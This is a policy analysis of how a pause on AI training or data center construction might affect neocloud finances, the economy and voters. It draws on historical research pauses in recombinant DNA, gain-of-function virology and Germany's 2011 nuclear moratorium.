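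Neoclouds would run into trouble first in a pause, and some are already close to it. CoreWeave, one of the best known, has $72 billion of liabilities and operates 51 data centers. It signs leases of 15 years or more but rents out the computing power on shorter contracts, so its customers could leave long before its leases end. In October the yield on one of its bonds passed 16%. Minevich cites a Reuters estimate that it had a nearly 63% chance of defaulting within five years. Estimates drawn from market prices tend to be too high, because investors also demand payment for bearing the risk. CoreWeave's chief executive called the market's moves irrational.

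A hypothetical example shows how a training pause could push a company like this into default. Suppose a neocloud has $10 billion of debt and $3 billion of annual revenue, 40% of it from customers who train models. It spends $1 billion a year running its data centers.

| Billions of dollars a year | Before a pause | With no training revenue |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 3.0 | 1.8 |
| Running costs | 1.0 | 1.0 |
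| Left to pay interest | 2.0 | 0.8 |
| Interest at 7% | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Interest at 15% | 1.5 | 1.5 |

Before the pause, the company can pay its interest at either rate. Without training revenue, it has $0.8 billion left, which just covers the interest at 7% but only about half of it at 15%.

The company would start paying 15% only as it refinanced its debt, because fixed-rate bonds keep their rate until they fall due. Each $1 billion refinanced at 15% instead of 7% would add $80 million to its annual interest bill. It has only $100 million to spare, so it would run short once it had refinanced more than $1.25 billion, an eighth of its debt. If a fifth of its debt fell due each year, that would happen within the first year.

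This example could be too pessimistic. Customers with long contracts might have to keep paying for computers they could not use for training. The same chips can also run existing models, so the neocloud could look for customers who want to do that, though other neoclouds would be doing the same and prices would fall. The example could also be too optimistic, because it leaves out repayment of the loan principal, which lenders might demand if they lost confidence and refused to refinance.

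### How the type of pause affects investors

A training pause with a fixed end date, perhaps six months away, would probably do limited damage. Data centers take years to plan and build, and companies would want as much computing power as possible when training resumed. Hyperscalers could keep building for the same reason that many rig owners kept their crews in 2010. They can also afford to wait, and Morgan Stanley considers the highest-rated ones largely insensitive to interest rates. The most heavily indebted neoclouds might still fail if their bonds fell due during the pause. Lenders would also have to believe the end date, which they might doubt because officials have extended several local data center moratoriums.

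A pause with no end date would make Luria's prediction much more likely to come true. Hyperscalers would have little reason to buy chips for training models that no one could legally train. They might keep building to serve more users of existing models, but they could put off much of their other construction. Nvidia would lose orders, and neoclouds would have to replace customers and refinance their debt at the same time.

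Companies would also try to get out of their contracts. In September, Oracle told the developer of its New Mexico site that delays in getting electricity counted as *force majeure*, an event beyond its control that could excuse or postpone its obligations. People familiar with the loan told reporters that Oracle would still have to pay its lease. If a government banned training, many AI companies would probably make the same argument, and some contracts already allow them to withdraw under certain conditions. Anthropic, for example, can withdraw from a $45 billion deal with the neocloud Nscale if a major project in West Virginia falls behind schedule. Until courts or negotiators settled who had to pay, lenders would struggle to judge which companies were safe.

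A halt to data center construction would hurt different companies than a training pause would. Training could continue, so demand for computing power would keep growing with no new data centers to meet it. Neoclouds with working data centers could charge more, and companies with unfinished ones would be in serious trouble. SB Energy, a developer that SoftBank controls, had completed no data centers by October but needed $174 billion to fulfill its contracts. Nscale had about 25,000 of its nearly 500,000 planned advanced chips running in August. Chipmakers would also lose sales, because their customers could install new chips only by replacing old ones. Electricians and construction workers would lose work almost immediately, whereas a training pause would affect them only if companies chose to stop building.

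An indefinite training pause is the most likely of the three to cause an AI winter, because hiring and confidence could fall along with funding. If nobody knew when training could resume, researchers would have less reason to stay in the field and investors less reason to support them. Bankruptcies among neoclouds would not be enough by themselves, because their data centers and chips would still exist and a stronger company could buy them cheaply. AI research might suffer very little. Minevich compares the present boom with the fiber-optic networks of the late 1990s, which lost investors a fortune but left cables that the internet kept using.

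### From failed neoclouds to a recession

For a pause to cause a recession, the losses would have to spread well beyond the neoclouds. They could spread through lending, because AI companies finance one another. Nvidia has guaranteed up to $105 billion of lease payments by OpenAI, one of its customers, on a data center campus in Ohio. If OpenAI stopped paying, Nvidia could owe the money just as its chip sales were falling. Mark Malek, chief investment officer at Siebert Financial, thinks trouble with Oracle's debt could spread to the rest of AI finance. He also warned that even a moderate slowdown in construction could shock the markets.

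The loss of investment would then affect the wider economy. If a halt cut the five big spenders' capital expenditure in half, that would remove about $400 billion of spending, a little over 1% of US GDP before subtracting imports. The US economy usually grows by 2% or 3% a year, so this might not cause a recession on its own. But share prices would also fall a lot. Richer households, which own most shares and account for a large part of consumer spending, might then cut back on things that have nothing to do with AI.

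Some effects of a pause would help the economy. The Federal Reserve's chairman, Kevin Warsh, has said heavy sales of technology bonds helped push up the government's borrowing costs. With fewer of these bonds on sale, mortgages and other loans could become cheaper. Economists at the research firm Oxford Economics think a slower buildout would reduce inflation, because AI companies would buy fewer of the chips that also go into consumer devices. Lower inflation would give the Federal Reserve more room to cut interest rates in a downturn. In the fall of 2026 it had little room, because the war and high oil prices were also raising inflation.

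A recession therefore seems unlikely after a short training pause but quite possible after a sudden nationwide halt to data center construction. Oxford Economics considers a nationwide halt unlikely. The risk from an indefinite training pause falls between the two, and would be greatest at a time like October 2026, when lenders were already worried.

### Would voters blame the pause for a crash?

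A crash during a pause could turn the public against the pause, since people would see the losses in their savings right away. Lower mortgage rates would arrive more slowly, and few people would connect them with AI policy. The companies would also have a strong incentive to blame the government, even for failures their own borrowing had caused.

Ed Yardeni, a veteran market analyst, is more optimistic about limits on AI. He calls investors' doubts about returns, electricity shortages, and the political backlash against data centers "healthy for the durability of the AI boom" because companies that can't get unlimited money have to choose their projects more carefully. If they build less unneeded capacity, fewer of them will collapse later. David Lebovitz of JPMorgan saw signs of this in October, when he said markets were starting to distinguish between AI companies, as Mathis reports in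 *Can soaring AI avoid a crash landing?* (2026).

Yardeni's argument supports gradual limits better than a sudden halt. The constraints he describes make building slower and more expensive but don't forbid it, and he expects hyperscalers to keep borrowing and spending. He also warned that stocks could fall further if the constraints got worse. A government that followed his reasoning would announce limits well in advance, let companies finish the data centers they had started, and set a date or a clear test for ending the pause. These steps would make a crash less likely, but computing power would keep growing in the meantime.

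Voters' reactions would also depend on whether the market fell before or after the pause. AI investment had already fallen without one. By mid-November, Nvidia had lost nearly $2 trillion, more than 30% of its value, since its record on October 6, and Jensen Huang had resigned as its chief executive. Global AI funding had dropped from $239.1 billion in the first quarter to $103.3 billion in the third. If prices keep falling, a later pause would wipe out less value, and voters might blame the companies for borrowing too much. If the boom recovers and a pause comes near its next peak, voters would be much more likely to blame the government. Minevich expects a wave of distressed data center projects between 2028 and 2031 with or without a pause, and a government that had recently imposed one would struggle to convince people that it hadn't caused them.

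## Two research pauses in biology: recombinant DNA and gain-of-function

American biologists and health officials have paused research several times since 1974 so that they could make it safer, with very different results. After scientists put off some recombinant DNA experiments that year, the US had safety rules within two years and a new industry within about six. In 2014 the government stopped funding some gain-of-function research on viruses. It took three years to write new rules and then applied them to only four projects. Matthew Barnett counted both pauses among the moratoriums that ended soon. But the government paused gain-of-function research again in 2025 and has since banned federal funding for the most dangerous kinds.

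### The 1974 letter and the Asilomar meeting

In the early 1970s, joining DNA from different organisms was a new technique, and nobody knew whether bacteria carrying foreign genes could make people ill or spread outside the laboratory. Biologists at a conference in 1973 decided to make their worries public, according to *A Controversy On Tape*, a history of the American debate over genetic engineering. In July 1974, Paul Berg of Stanford University and ten colleagues published a letter asking scientists worldwide to postpone certain experiments.

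*Trust in Science* describes the two kinds of experiment named in the letter. One involved genes for antibiotic resistance or bacterial toxins, and the other involved DNA from animal viruses, including some that cause cancer. Most biology could continue as before. Berg's group also asked the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the US government's main funder of medical research, to set up a committee to write guidelines, and proposed an international meeting early the next year to decide what to do.

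The group had no power to enforce any of this, but other scientists appear to have complied. The signers included Herbert Boyer and Stanley Cohen, who had developed the technique and had a lot to gain from using it.

The meeting took place from February 24 to 27, 1975, at Asilomar, a conference center on the California coast. *Two golden anniversaries in the biological sciences* (Imperiale and Casadevall, 2025) notes that individual scientists organized the meeting, whereas governments negotiated the treaty against biological weapons that took effect a month later. About 140 people came, most of them biologists. Lawyers warned them that they could be liable if a laboratory worker or a neighbor fell ill, which made some more eager to agree on precautions.

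They decided to resume most of the work after a seven-month halt, with precautions that depended on the risk. Low-risk experiments needed little more than good laboratory practice. Riskier ones needed sealed rooms, or bacteria weakened so that they could not survive outside the lab. The most dangerous experiments would still have to wait.

NIH's new committee met as soon as the conference ended and took 16 months to turn these principles into detailed rules. Critics thought an early draft was too lax, and the committee tightened it. The final guidelines, released on June 23, 1976, set four levels of laboratory security and banned several kinds of experiment. NIH could withdraw a university's grants if its scientists broke the rules, but companies that took no federal money were free to ignore the rules.

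### Cambridge stops the research again

The public backlash came after the scientists had ended their halt, and it was directed at the research. On the day NIH released its guidelines, the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, held a hearing on Harvard University's plan to build a laboratory for the riskier experiments. The mayor, Alfred Vellucci, feared that scientists might create an incurable disease or even a monster. Harvard's biologists were divided. In July the council called for a three-month moratorium on the riskier work, and later extended it into 1977.

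The city appointed a review board of local residents who had no part in the research. The board met for more than four months and questioned scientists for and against the laboratory. In January 1977 it recommended letting the research go ahead under the NIH guidelines, with a few extra safeguards. The city council made the recommendations law in February.

Cambridge caught up in about seven months, even though most board members knew little about the subject at the start. NIH had already written the technical rules, so residents only had to decide whether those rules were good enough for their city. A city that paused AI development today would have no such rules to adopt.

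The argument spread well beyond Cambridge, even though the public had lost nothing from the scientists' halt. Several other university towns debated local restrictions, and Maryland and New York passed state laws. In March 1977, protesters interrupted a National Academy of Sciences forum in Washington with chants of "We shall not be cloned."

### The bills that failed

In 1977 members of Congress introduced more than a dozen bills on recombinant DNA. Most of the important ones would have extended the safety rules to private companies, and Senator Edward Kennedy wanted a national commission, independent of NIH, to regulate the research. Scientists, led in part by the American Society for Microbiology, lobbied hard against the bills. They also had new evidence from specialists in infectious disease, who had concluded that the weakened laboratory bacteria were very unlikely to start an epidemic,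 whatever genes scientists put into them.

Kennedy withdrew support from his own bill that September. A milder House proposal to apply the NIH guidelines to everyone never reached a vote in 1978, and Congress then lost interest.

Congress disengaged, but the government as a whole did not. NIH relaxed its guidelines at the end of 1978, as the evidence of danger weakened, but the health secretary also put more people from outside science on NIH's advisory committee. Universities still follow a version of the guidelines. In August 2026, NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026) proposed replacing them with a policy that would cover all biohazards, including germs that nobody has modified. The proposal was still under consideration in late November, according to Harvard Medical School's *Immediate*, a list of regulatory changes for researchers.

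### Genentech and the investors

Boyer and the venture capitalist Robert Swanson founded Genentech in April 1976 to make drugs using recombinant DNA. This was more than a year after Asilomar and two months before the NIH issued its guidelines. The investment firm Kleiner & Perkins initially put in $100,000, and the company continued to raise money while Cambridge held its hearings and Congress considered its bills.

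In 1978 Genentech and its academic partners made human insulin in bacteria, and the drug company Eli Lilly agreed to develop it. The guidelines had given them an advantage because they used a gene assembled from chemicals, which faced lighter restrictions than a gene taken from human cells. A rival team from Harvard used human genetic material and had to take its work to a high-security military laboratory in England.

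Genentech sold shares to the public on October 14, 1980, at $35 each. The price reached $88 within an hour and closed at about $71. The company raised roughly $35 million, though it had no drug of its own on the market.

The recombinant DNA halt did not cause a funding collapse, but it was an easy test because there was hardly any industry in 1974 for investors to abandon. A young company with a few employees also had no capital costs comparable to data centers, whereas an AI pause would begin after the industry had borrowed hundreds of billions of dollars. The later years are more informative because investors bought shares even though they knew that many people feared the technology and that Congress might restrict it. They expected valuable products. Some investors might keep funding AI for the same reason, provided they thought the restrictions would end or would still allow a viable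 business.

Cambridge's caution did not keep the biotechnology industry away either. Companies began moving there in the early 1980s, and the city became one of the industry's main centers. Harvard and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology were the main attraction, but companies also knew what the city's ordinance allowed them to do, which they could not know in towns that had not yet debated the issue.

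### Did the scientists leave out the hard questions?

Asilomar's organizers concentrated on laboratory accidents and kept biological weapons and the genetic engineering of humans off the agenda. Kennedy complained in 1975 that scientists alone had imposed and lifted the halt, although the consequences went far beyond their expertise. The historian Susan Wright later argued that scientists kept control of the issue by defining it as a technical problem that they were best qualified to solve.

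The organizers knew about the wider questions. For an earlier meeting at Asilomar in 1973, Berg had invited a speaker who had written about gene therapy, and around the same time he corresponded with the bioethicist Leon Kass, according to *Asilomar, Gene Cloning’s Origins, and Its Commercial Fate*. The public was interested too. *Shifting Values and Shifting Risks* describes a magazine for doctors that felt it had to reassure readers in May 1973 that human genetic engineering meant new treatments and "No Brave New World".

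Some scientists were also concerned about their own work. At the 1973 meeting, Francis Black of Yale University warned that safety precautions would reduce the number of grants and slow the search for a cure for cancer. He thought scientists who believed in that search should accept some risk.

The narrow agenda is probably why the participants could agree in four days. They knew how to make a laboratory safer, but they had no special authority on whether people should alter human genes, and they might have agreed on nothing if they had tried to settle that question. They left it open, and when the gene-editing tool CRISPR made it urgent in the 2010s, scientists again held informal discussions, published a call for a ban on some uses and then organized a conference.

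Wright's criticism is more convincing about who held power than about whether the rules were bad. The accidents people feared in the 1970s did not happen, and the Cambridge board, which had no reason to protect Harvard, largely endorsed NIH's work. But AI companies that wrote the terms of their own pause could also choose which dangers counted, and they would have much more money at stake.

### The bird flu pause of 2012

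"Gain-of-function" can mean any change that gives an organism a new or stronger property. The controversial kind makes a virus more contagious or more deadly, so that scientists can learn which natural strains might cause a pandemic and prepare for them. Critics fear that an altered virus could escape and start a pandemic.

The modern dispute began in late 2011, when a US advisory board on biosecurity reviewed two unpublished papers on bird flu. The virus had killed more than half of the few people known to have caught it, but it did not spread between humans. For the studies, researchers had made versions that could spread through the air between ferrets, which scientists use as stand-ins for people. *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens* (Epstein, 2025) reviews the policies that followed.

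In January 2012, 39 flu researchers agreed to pause this kind of work for 60 days, but the pause lasted a year. In December 2012 NIH asked flu scientists from several countries to comment on draft rules for funding such experiments. The researchers ended their pause the next month, and the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), NIH's parent department, issued the final rules in February 2013. To get funding, researchers had to meet seven conditions, including that the virus could arise in nature and that no safer experiment would answer the question. Officials above the funding agency made the final decision.

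This pause resembled the one in 1974. The scientists doing the work called it in response to intense public debate about their experiments, and a funding agency had drafted rules by the time they ended it. But the rules at first covered only one type of bird flu, with another added later in 2013. Many scientists outside the field still thought the research should not happen at all.

### The funding pause of 2014

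The next halt came from the White House in 2014, after government laboratories admitted to mishandling live anthrax, finding forgotten vials of smallpox, and contaminating a mild flu sample with deadly bird flu. None of these accidents involved gain-of-function research, but they made people doubt that even the best laboratories could contain an enhanced virus. On October 17 the government stopped funding research that could be expected to make influenza or the SARS and MERS viruses more dangerous or more contagious in mammals.

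The pause would last until the government had completed a "robust and broad deliberative process" and adopted a new policy. Agency heads could exempt research urgently needed for public health or national security.

The pause stopped only 21 projects, and officials later let 10 of them go ahead, according to Scientific American's *U.S. Lifts Moratorium on Funding Controversial, High-Risk Virus Research*. The exemptions may have been justified, but they reduced the pressure on officials to end the pause, since the projects with the best case for continuing no longer had to wait.

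Scientists were divided. The Cambridge Working Group wanted to curtail the creation of potential pandemic viruses until somebody had measured the risks and compared them with those of safer methods. Scientists for Science, which included the leaders of both bird flu studies, argued that researchers could do the work safely. It also said that nobody could weigh the risks against the benefits accurately, because research results are so often unexpected.

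The government deliberated thoroughly and slowly. The National Academies held meetings in December 2014 and March 2016, and a contractor delivered a 1,000-page analysis of risks and benefits that April. The biosecurity board made its recommendations in May. The White House turned them into guidance for government departments in January 2017, days before President Obama left office. HHS took another 11 months to write its own version, and NIH lifted the pause on December 19, 2017, more than three years after it began.

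There was no general backlash, and investors did not pull out, because there were no customers and hardly any companies involved. A few laboratories bore the losses. Paul Duprex, a microbiologist at Boston University, described colleagues who were left in limbo and had spent much of their time justifying their work, according to *Feds lift gain-of-function research pause, offer guidance*, a report from CIDRAP, an infectious disease center at the University of Minnesota.

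### Four reviews in seven years

Under the new rules, a project had to meet eight criteria, including that the virus was a credible source of a future pandemic, that the potential benefits justified the risks, and that no safer method would work equally well. A panel of HHS officials had to review each proposal before NIH could fund it.

Some experts saw problems immediately. Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist then at Harvard, called the policy "a small step forward" but thought researchers could easily get around the test for safer methods by asking a question so specific that only the dangerous experiment would answer it. Tom Inglesby of Johns Hopkins University would have liked to see the framework working before the government ended the moratorium. NIH's director, Francis Collins, said the policy was not "a particularly significant change".

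Inglesby's caution proved justified. HHS reviewed only four projects under the framework, and ASPR's *Research Reviews*, the official record kept by the department's emergency preparedness office, gives the outcomes:

| Referred for review | Decision |
|---|---|
| 2018, two bird flu projects stopped by the 2014 pause | Approved with changes |
| 2019, a network of flu research centers | Funded only after removal of the enhanced-virus work |
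| 2024, details not published | Not funded |

The panel rejected the most dangerous work in two of the four cases it reviewed, but few projects reached it. Epstein reports that people who helped design the policy were surprised by how few. In a separate survey of biosafety professionals, 63 of 361 respondents said their institutions did research that might create enhanced pandemic viruses. Some may have misunderstood the definition, and several may have worked at the same institution. Unless that explains the gap, most of this research was not being reviewed.

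The framework's design makes this plausible. A project went to the panel only if the agency that wanted to fund it decided that the result was likely to be both highly contagious and highly dangerous. Scientists could reasonably say they didn't know what an experiment would produce before doing it. The White House guidance also exempted work done for vaccines or for monitoring natural viruses, although those purposes don't make an enhanced virus any safer.

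### From a pandemic to a ban

The Covid pandemic made an obscure policy the subject of a national argument. The virus appeared in Wuhan, a Chinese city with a leading coronavirus laboratory that had received some NIH money. No definitive evidence yet shows whether the virus came from an animal or a laboratory. NIH says the project it funded could not have produced the Covid virus, because the viruses in that project were too different from it.

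NIH had also decided that the project fell outside both the 2014 pause and the 2017 framework. At a Senate hearing in July 2021, Senator Rand Paul insisted that NIH had funded gain-of-function research in Wuhan, and Anthony Fauci, one of its senior officials, denied it. Epstein thinks much of the dispute was about what the term meant. Paul used it for any research that made a virus more harmful, while Fauci used it for research that required a special review.

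In December 2022, Congress finally told the White House to establish or update a policy on such research. The biosecurity board recommended wider coverage in March 2023, and the White House published a stronger policy in May 2024. The new policy removed the exemptions for vaccines and monitoring. But it also dropped what Epstein considers the most important safeguard, the requirement that the virus be a credible source of a future pandemic.

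The policy was due to take effect on May 6, 2025. The day before, President Trump issued an executive order directing officials to revise or replace it within 120 days and to suspend dangerous gain-of-function research in the meantime. NIH ended its support for such work in countries of concern or with inadequate oversight, and suspended the rest, according to a notice quoted in the University of Maine's *research compliance*.

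The new suspension was broader than the one in 2014. 虎嗅网's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026) reports that it stopped 40 projects, about half of them on tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable. Officials also stopped some antibody research.

The replacement, *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, is dated July 20, 2026, more than ten months after it was due. It bans federal funding for research that makes a biological agent more dangerous in any of seven ways and could have serious consequences for society. Research that might fall into this category needs approval from a new independent body.

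The 2026 policy fixes the main weakness of the 2017 framework. Researchers must declare in writing whether their work might qualify, and the new body can audit up to a quarter of those who say it doesn't. An institution that breaks the rules can lose its federal life-sciences funding for up to five years.

The definition is still a problem, because the policy bans research that could have "significant negative societal consequences", which it defines as an event with a "substantially negative outcome". Lipsitch, who had wanted stricter rules for years, thought the policy could turn out too lax or too strict. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins thought it was meant to discourage all research on infectious disease. The American Society for Microbiology said it would make the country less able to respond to outbreaks, according to CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten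 oversight of foreign collaboration*.

In late November 2026, more than 18 months after the order, the suspended projects were still on hold, and NIH had not explained how it would apply the policy. One part of the policy gave agencies until November 17 (120 days) to issue guidance, but another part gave them 180 days.

Stronger rules in 2017 might not have prevented the ban, because the argument over Covid's origins would have been bitter anyway. But the weak framework made the ban easier to justify. When people asked what the government had done to prevent an accident, officials could point to only three reviews in the two years before the pandemic. AI companies that welcome weak rules after a pause could face much harsher ones after an accident.

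### Why one pause produced better rules

| Halt | Who called it | Planned length | Actual length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA, 1974 | Scientists in the field | Until a meeting early in 1975 | 7 months for most experiments |
| Bird flu, 2012 | Scientists in the field | 60 days | 1 year |
| Gain-of-function, 2014 | White House | Until a new policy | 3 years and 2 months |
| Gain-of-function, 2025 | President | Until a new policy, due in 120 days | Over 18 months, not yet ended |

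Deadlines only partly explain how long the pauses lasted. The bird flu researchers missed theirs by ten months, and the officials who had to replace the 2024 policy missed theirs by about as much. The 1975 meeting was a more effective deadline because the scientists who attended were also waiting to go back to work, whereas the officials who wrote the gain-of-function policies lost nothing by being late.

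Agreement among scientists mattered more. In 1974 the leading researchers thought the danger was plausible enough to justify stopping, and within a few years most of them thought it was small. They disagreed about details, and a few prominent biologists opposed the work altogether, but they agreed enough to write rules. Gain-of-function researchers and their critics have disagreed since 2011 about whether the experiments are worth doing at all. A longer process did not produce agreement, because the evidence could not settle the question. Recombinant DNA researchers could test whether weakened bacteria survived outside the laboratory, but nobody could run a similar test for an accident that might happen once in many decades and kill millions of people.

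It also helped that recombinant DNA soon became a basic tool in biology. Thousands of scientists had a reason to demand clear rules, and NIH could revise the rules as it learned which precautions were unnecessary. The 2017 framework handled less than one project a year, which was too few for anyone to tell whether it worked and gave few people outside the field a reason to ask.

As with recombinant DNA, many people want to use AI, but AI experts are at least as divided as virologists. No laboratory test can settle the disagreement between those who think advanced AI could kill everyone and those who think the danger is exaggerated. A pause to write rules on audits or incident reports could turn out like Asilomar, since people on both sides can accept such rules. A pause until experts agree that AI is safe would be more like the 2014 gain-of-function pause.

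NIH could withhold funding in both cases, so that power can't explain the difference between them. It does explain why scientists obeyed, and why the rules have never fully covered research that companies pay for themselves, which is their largest gap. Kennedy's bill would have closed that gap in 1977. According to the 2026 policy, stopping all dangerous gain-of-function research would still take a new law. Private companies pay for nearly all frontier AI development, so the government could not pause it by withholding grants.

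## Germany's 2011 nuclear moratorium

In March 2011 the German government shut the country's oldest nuclear reactors for three months. None of them restarted, and Germany closed its last reactors in April 2023. But Germany had passed a law to give up nuclear power nine years before the moratorium, so politicians already had an exit plan. The case therefore seems to support Matthew Barnett's prediction that a pause can turn into a ban only weakly.

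### From longer lifetimes to an exit

Germans began protesting against nuclear power in the 1970s, according to Clean Energy Wire's *The history behind Germany's nuclear phase-out* (2021). In 1975, 28,000 people occupied a building site at Wyhl, in the southwestern state of Baden-Württemberg, and stopped a nuclear plant from being built there. Fallout from the Chernobyl accident reached much of the country in 1986, and no new commercial reactor opened after 1989. The Green Party, which grew largely out of the protests, entered the national government in 1998 as the junior partner of the Social Democrats. Two years later, the coalition agreed with the big utilities to close each reactor after about 32 years of operation. The agreement became law in 2002 and would have closed the last reactor in about 2022.

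Angela Merkel, who led the conservative Christian Democrats (CDU), promised to undo the law. She became chancellor in 2005 but had to govern with the Social Democrats until 2009. In autumn 2010 her new coalition extended the lives of the seven oldest reactors by eight years and the other ten by fourteen. About 40,000 people protested in Berlin.

On March 11, 2011, an earthquake and tsunami caused meltdowns at the Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan. Within four days, Chancellor Angela Merkel suspended the lifetime extensions for German reactors for three months and announced that the seven reactors dating from 1980 or earlier would shut down for the same period. An eighth, Krümmel, was already out of service and stayed shut. World Nuclear News' *RWE appeals against German moratorium* valued the lost electricity at more than €1 billion over the three months. Merkel, a trained physicist, said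 an accident in a country as advanced as Japan had changed her view of the risk.

Many people suspected that Merkel was also thinking of the upcoming state election in Baden-Württemberg. The CDU had governed there for 58 years, and its state premier was a prominent supporter of nuclear power. If the moratorium was meant to save him, it failed. On March 27 the Greens won enough votes to lead a German state government for the first time. A bitter dispute over a new railway station in Stuttgart also hurt the CDU, but voters who wanted reactors closed had little reason to reward a party that had extended the reactors' lifetimes five months earlier.

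Merkel had meanwhile appointed an ethics commission of 17 people, including scientists, politicians and church leaders, but nobody from the nuclear operators. It worked for eight weeks. In May the government's technical advisers reported that German reactors were better protected against floods and power failures than Fukushima's had been. The ethics commission still recommended leaving nuclear power within a decade, because nobody could rule out a disaster and Germany had less dangerous ways to make electricity.

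On June 30, more than 80% of the members of the Bundestag, the federal parliament, voted to close the eight idle reactors for good and the remaining nine by the end of 2022. The Left Party voted against the bill only because it wanted a faster exit and a ban in the constitution.

### Did the moratorium cause the exit?

The nine newer reactors are the best evidence that the moratorium did not cause the exit. They kept running throughout the three months, and parliament gave them closing dates anyway. The old law explains much of why the seven oldest closed. Under its 32-year limit, a reactor that started in 1980 would have closed in 2012, so without Merkel's extension most of the seven would have had only a year or so left. The final closing date of 2022 was also about the same as under the old law, so Germany had largely gone back to its earlier schedule.

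After Fukushima, no large party would defend the reactors. The Social Democrats and Greens had written the first exit law, and the CDU had just lost one of its safest states. The four utilities that owned the reactors objected, but they also owned coal and gas plants. *The Private and External Costs of Germany's Nuclear Phase-Out* (Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha, 2020) estimates that the closures cut annual operating profits from nuclear power by $1.6 billion and raised those from coal by about $0.7 billion. The gain from coal probably softened the utilities' opposition. The extension that let them run the reactors into the 2030s was also worth less than it seemed, because they would have had to pay a new tax on nuclear fuel.

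The moratorium still made the exit easier. The oldest reactors were already off, so the government could keep them closed by doing nothing, while restarting them would have required a minister's approval only weeks after Fukushima. Germans also saw that they could manage without those reactors. Because the three months ended in June, politicians had to decide while the public was still alarmed. In the US, support for offshore drilling had largely recovered within a year of the Deepwater Horizon spill. If the German government had waited a year, it might have kept some of the extensions, though it would still have faced the Greens and a hostile public.

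France and Britain kept their reactors after the same accident. Britain asked its chief nuclear inspector to review reactor safety while the reactors kept running. Dialogue Earth's *How Germany learned to hate nuclear power* reports that 68% of people in France favored nuclear power. France did pass a law in 2015 to cut nuclear power's share of its electricity from 75% to 50% by 2025, but two years later the government called the target unrealistic, and the country still had 57 reactors in 2026. Neither France nor Britain had a strong Green Party in government or a nuclear phase-out law that its parliament had recently overturned.

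Japan is a better test of whether a long halt must become permanent. It shut down all its reactors after the Fukushima accident, a much wider and longer halt than Germany's. In 2014 the government decided to restart those that passed a safety check, and Japan partly returned to nuclear power.

An AI pause in the US would initially lack most of the conditions that made the German halt permanent. Congress has never passed a law to end frontier AI development, and neither main party grew out of opposition to AI. AI companies also don't own an older business that would profit from a pause, as the German utilities did, although Google and Microsoft could survive on revenue from their other products. A pause would be more likely to become permanent if it came after years of organized campaigning, and the fights over data centers could be the early stage of such a campaign.

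### The lawsuits and the compensation

The government had acted so fast that its legal position was weak. It had not asked independent regulators whether the plants were safe. Leading federal and state politicians agreed on the shutdown, and state ministries then had to issue the orders, according to Lang and Lang's *EnBW* (2016). The utility RWE shut its Biblis A reactor immediately but sued the state of Hesse on April 1, arguing that the reactor met every safety requirement and the state therefore had no legal grounds to close it. A court in Hesse agreed, and Germany's highest administrative court upheld the decision, according to World Nuclear News' *German nuclear shutdown unlawful*.

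RWE then sought €235 million in damages. Its rival EnBW had obeyed the order without challenging it, and later sought €261 million. A court in Bonn rejected EnBW's claim in 2016 because the company had not used every legal means to stop the shutdown when it was ordered, according to World Nuclear News' *German court rejects EnBW's nuclear compensation claim*. To protect any later claim for damages, AI companies would probably sue as soon as a pause began, even if they privately supported it.

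The exit law cost the government more. In December 2016 the Federal Constitutional Court ruled that parliament had the right to close the reactors. It also ruled that the state owed some of the utilities money for electricity that the 2002 law had allowed them to produce and for investments they had made because of the 2010 extension, which had lasted only a few months. The government settled in 2021 for about €2.4 billion, most of it for RWE and the Swedish company Vattenfall, and the utilities dropped their lawsuits. They got nothing for the extra years of operation that Merkel had granted and then taken away.

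### What the exit cost the public

The compensation was small compared with the cost of replacing the electricity. Jarvis and colleagues estimated that cost for 2011 to 2017, when ten of the seventeen reactors closed. They trained a machine learning model on hourly records from power plants to predict each plant's output from demand, weather, fuel prices and the other plants available. They then ran the model for every hour of the period, once with the closures and once as if the ten reactors had stayed open.

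The closures cut nuclear output by 53 terawatt-hours a year, or 38%. Hard coal replaced more than half of this, imports about a fifth and gas somewhat less. The closures raised wholesale electricity prices by only 3.9%, but burning the extra coal and gas released soot and other pollutants that killed about 1,100 people a year. Valuing each life at $7.9 million, Jarvis and colleagues put the cost of these deaths at $8.7 billion a year. Carbon dioxide accounted for another $1.8 billion, and the total was about $12 billion.

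Closing the ten reactors lowered the risk of a nuclear accident and reduced radioactive waste. Estimates of the damage from Fukushima range from $330 billion to $750 billion. The closures cost $12 billion a year, so they would have had to prevent an accident of that size every 28 to 63 years for the benefits to match the costs, leaving aside the savings on waste. All of Germany's reactors together had run for about 50 years without such an accident.

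The death toll is the least certain part of the estimate. When the researchers used readings from pollution monitors near the power plants instead of the plants' reported emissions, the cost of the deaths fell by half, to $4.3 billion. This method counted only people living within 20 kilometers of a plant, so it probably missed some deaths farther away. The journal version, *The private and external costs of Germany's nuclear phase-out* (2022), puts the total at €3 billion to €8 billion a year.

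Critics have also questioned the main estimate's assumption that Germany would have built just as much wind and solar power if the reactors had stayed open. After deciding to leave nuclear power, the government raised its 2020 target for renewables from 30% of electricity to 35%, which required about 30 terawatt-hours more by 2017. If the exit caused all of that growth, the power that replaced the reactors was much cleaner than the main estimate assumes. The researchers tested this possibility but considered it an extreme case. Appunn (2023), in *Q&A*, notes the further objection that the European Union caps total emissions from power plants, so extra carbon dioxide from Germany should mean less from other countries. This could remove most of the climate damage but not the deaths from air pollution.

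In Grist's *The cost of Germany going off nuclear power*, Mark Delucchi, a researcher not involved in the study, thought it mattered more how much nuclear power the world should have once it stops using fossil fuels. That is a fair point about energy policy, but people died from coal smoke in the meantime. Even the lower estimates suggest that the exit did more harm than good in its first years. The moratorium caused only part of this harm, since most of the oldest reactors would have closed by about 2012 under the earlier law.

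These deaths caused no backlash. Nobody can tell which patients with heart or lung disease would have lived if a reactor had stayed open, and Jarvis told Grist that air pollution had been "a second order consideration at best" in the debate. An AI pause could do similarly hidden harm. If it delayed a new drug by two years, the patients who died waiting would probably never know the pause had affected them, so a lack of public anger would not show that the pause had done little harm.

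### How opinion changed

In June 2011, 54% of Germans supported Merkel's response to Fukushima in a poll for the broadcaster ARD. By April 2023, only a third thought it was right to close the last three reactors, according to Business Standard's *Majority of Germans oppose imminent nuclear phase out says survey*. Support was highest among people aged 18 to 34, at 50%, although they were too young to remember Chernobyl.

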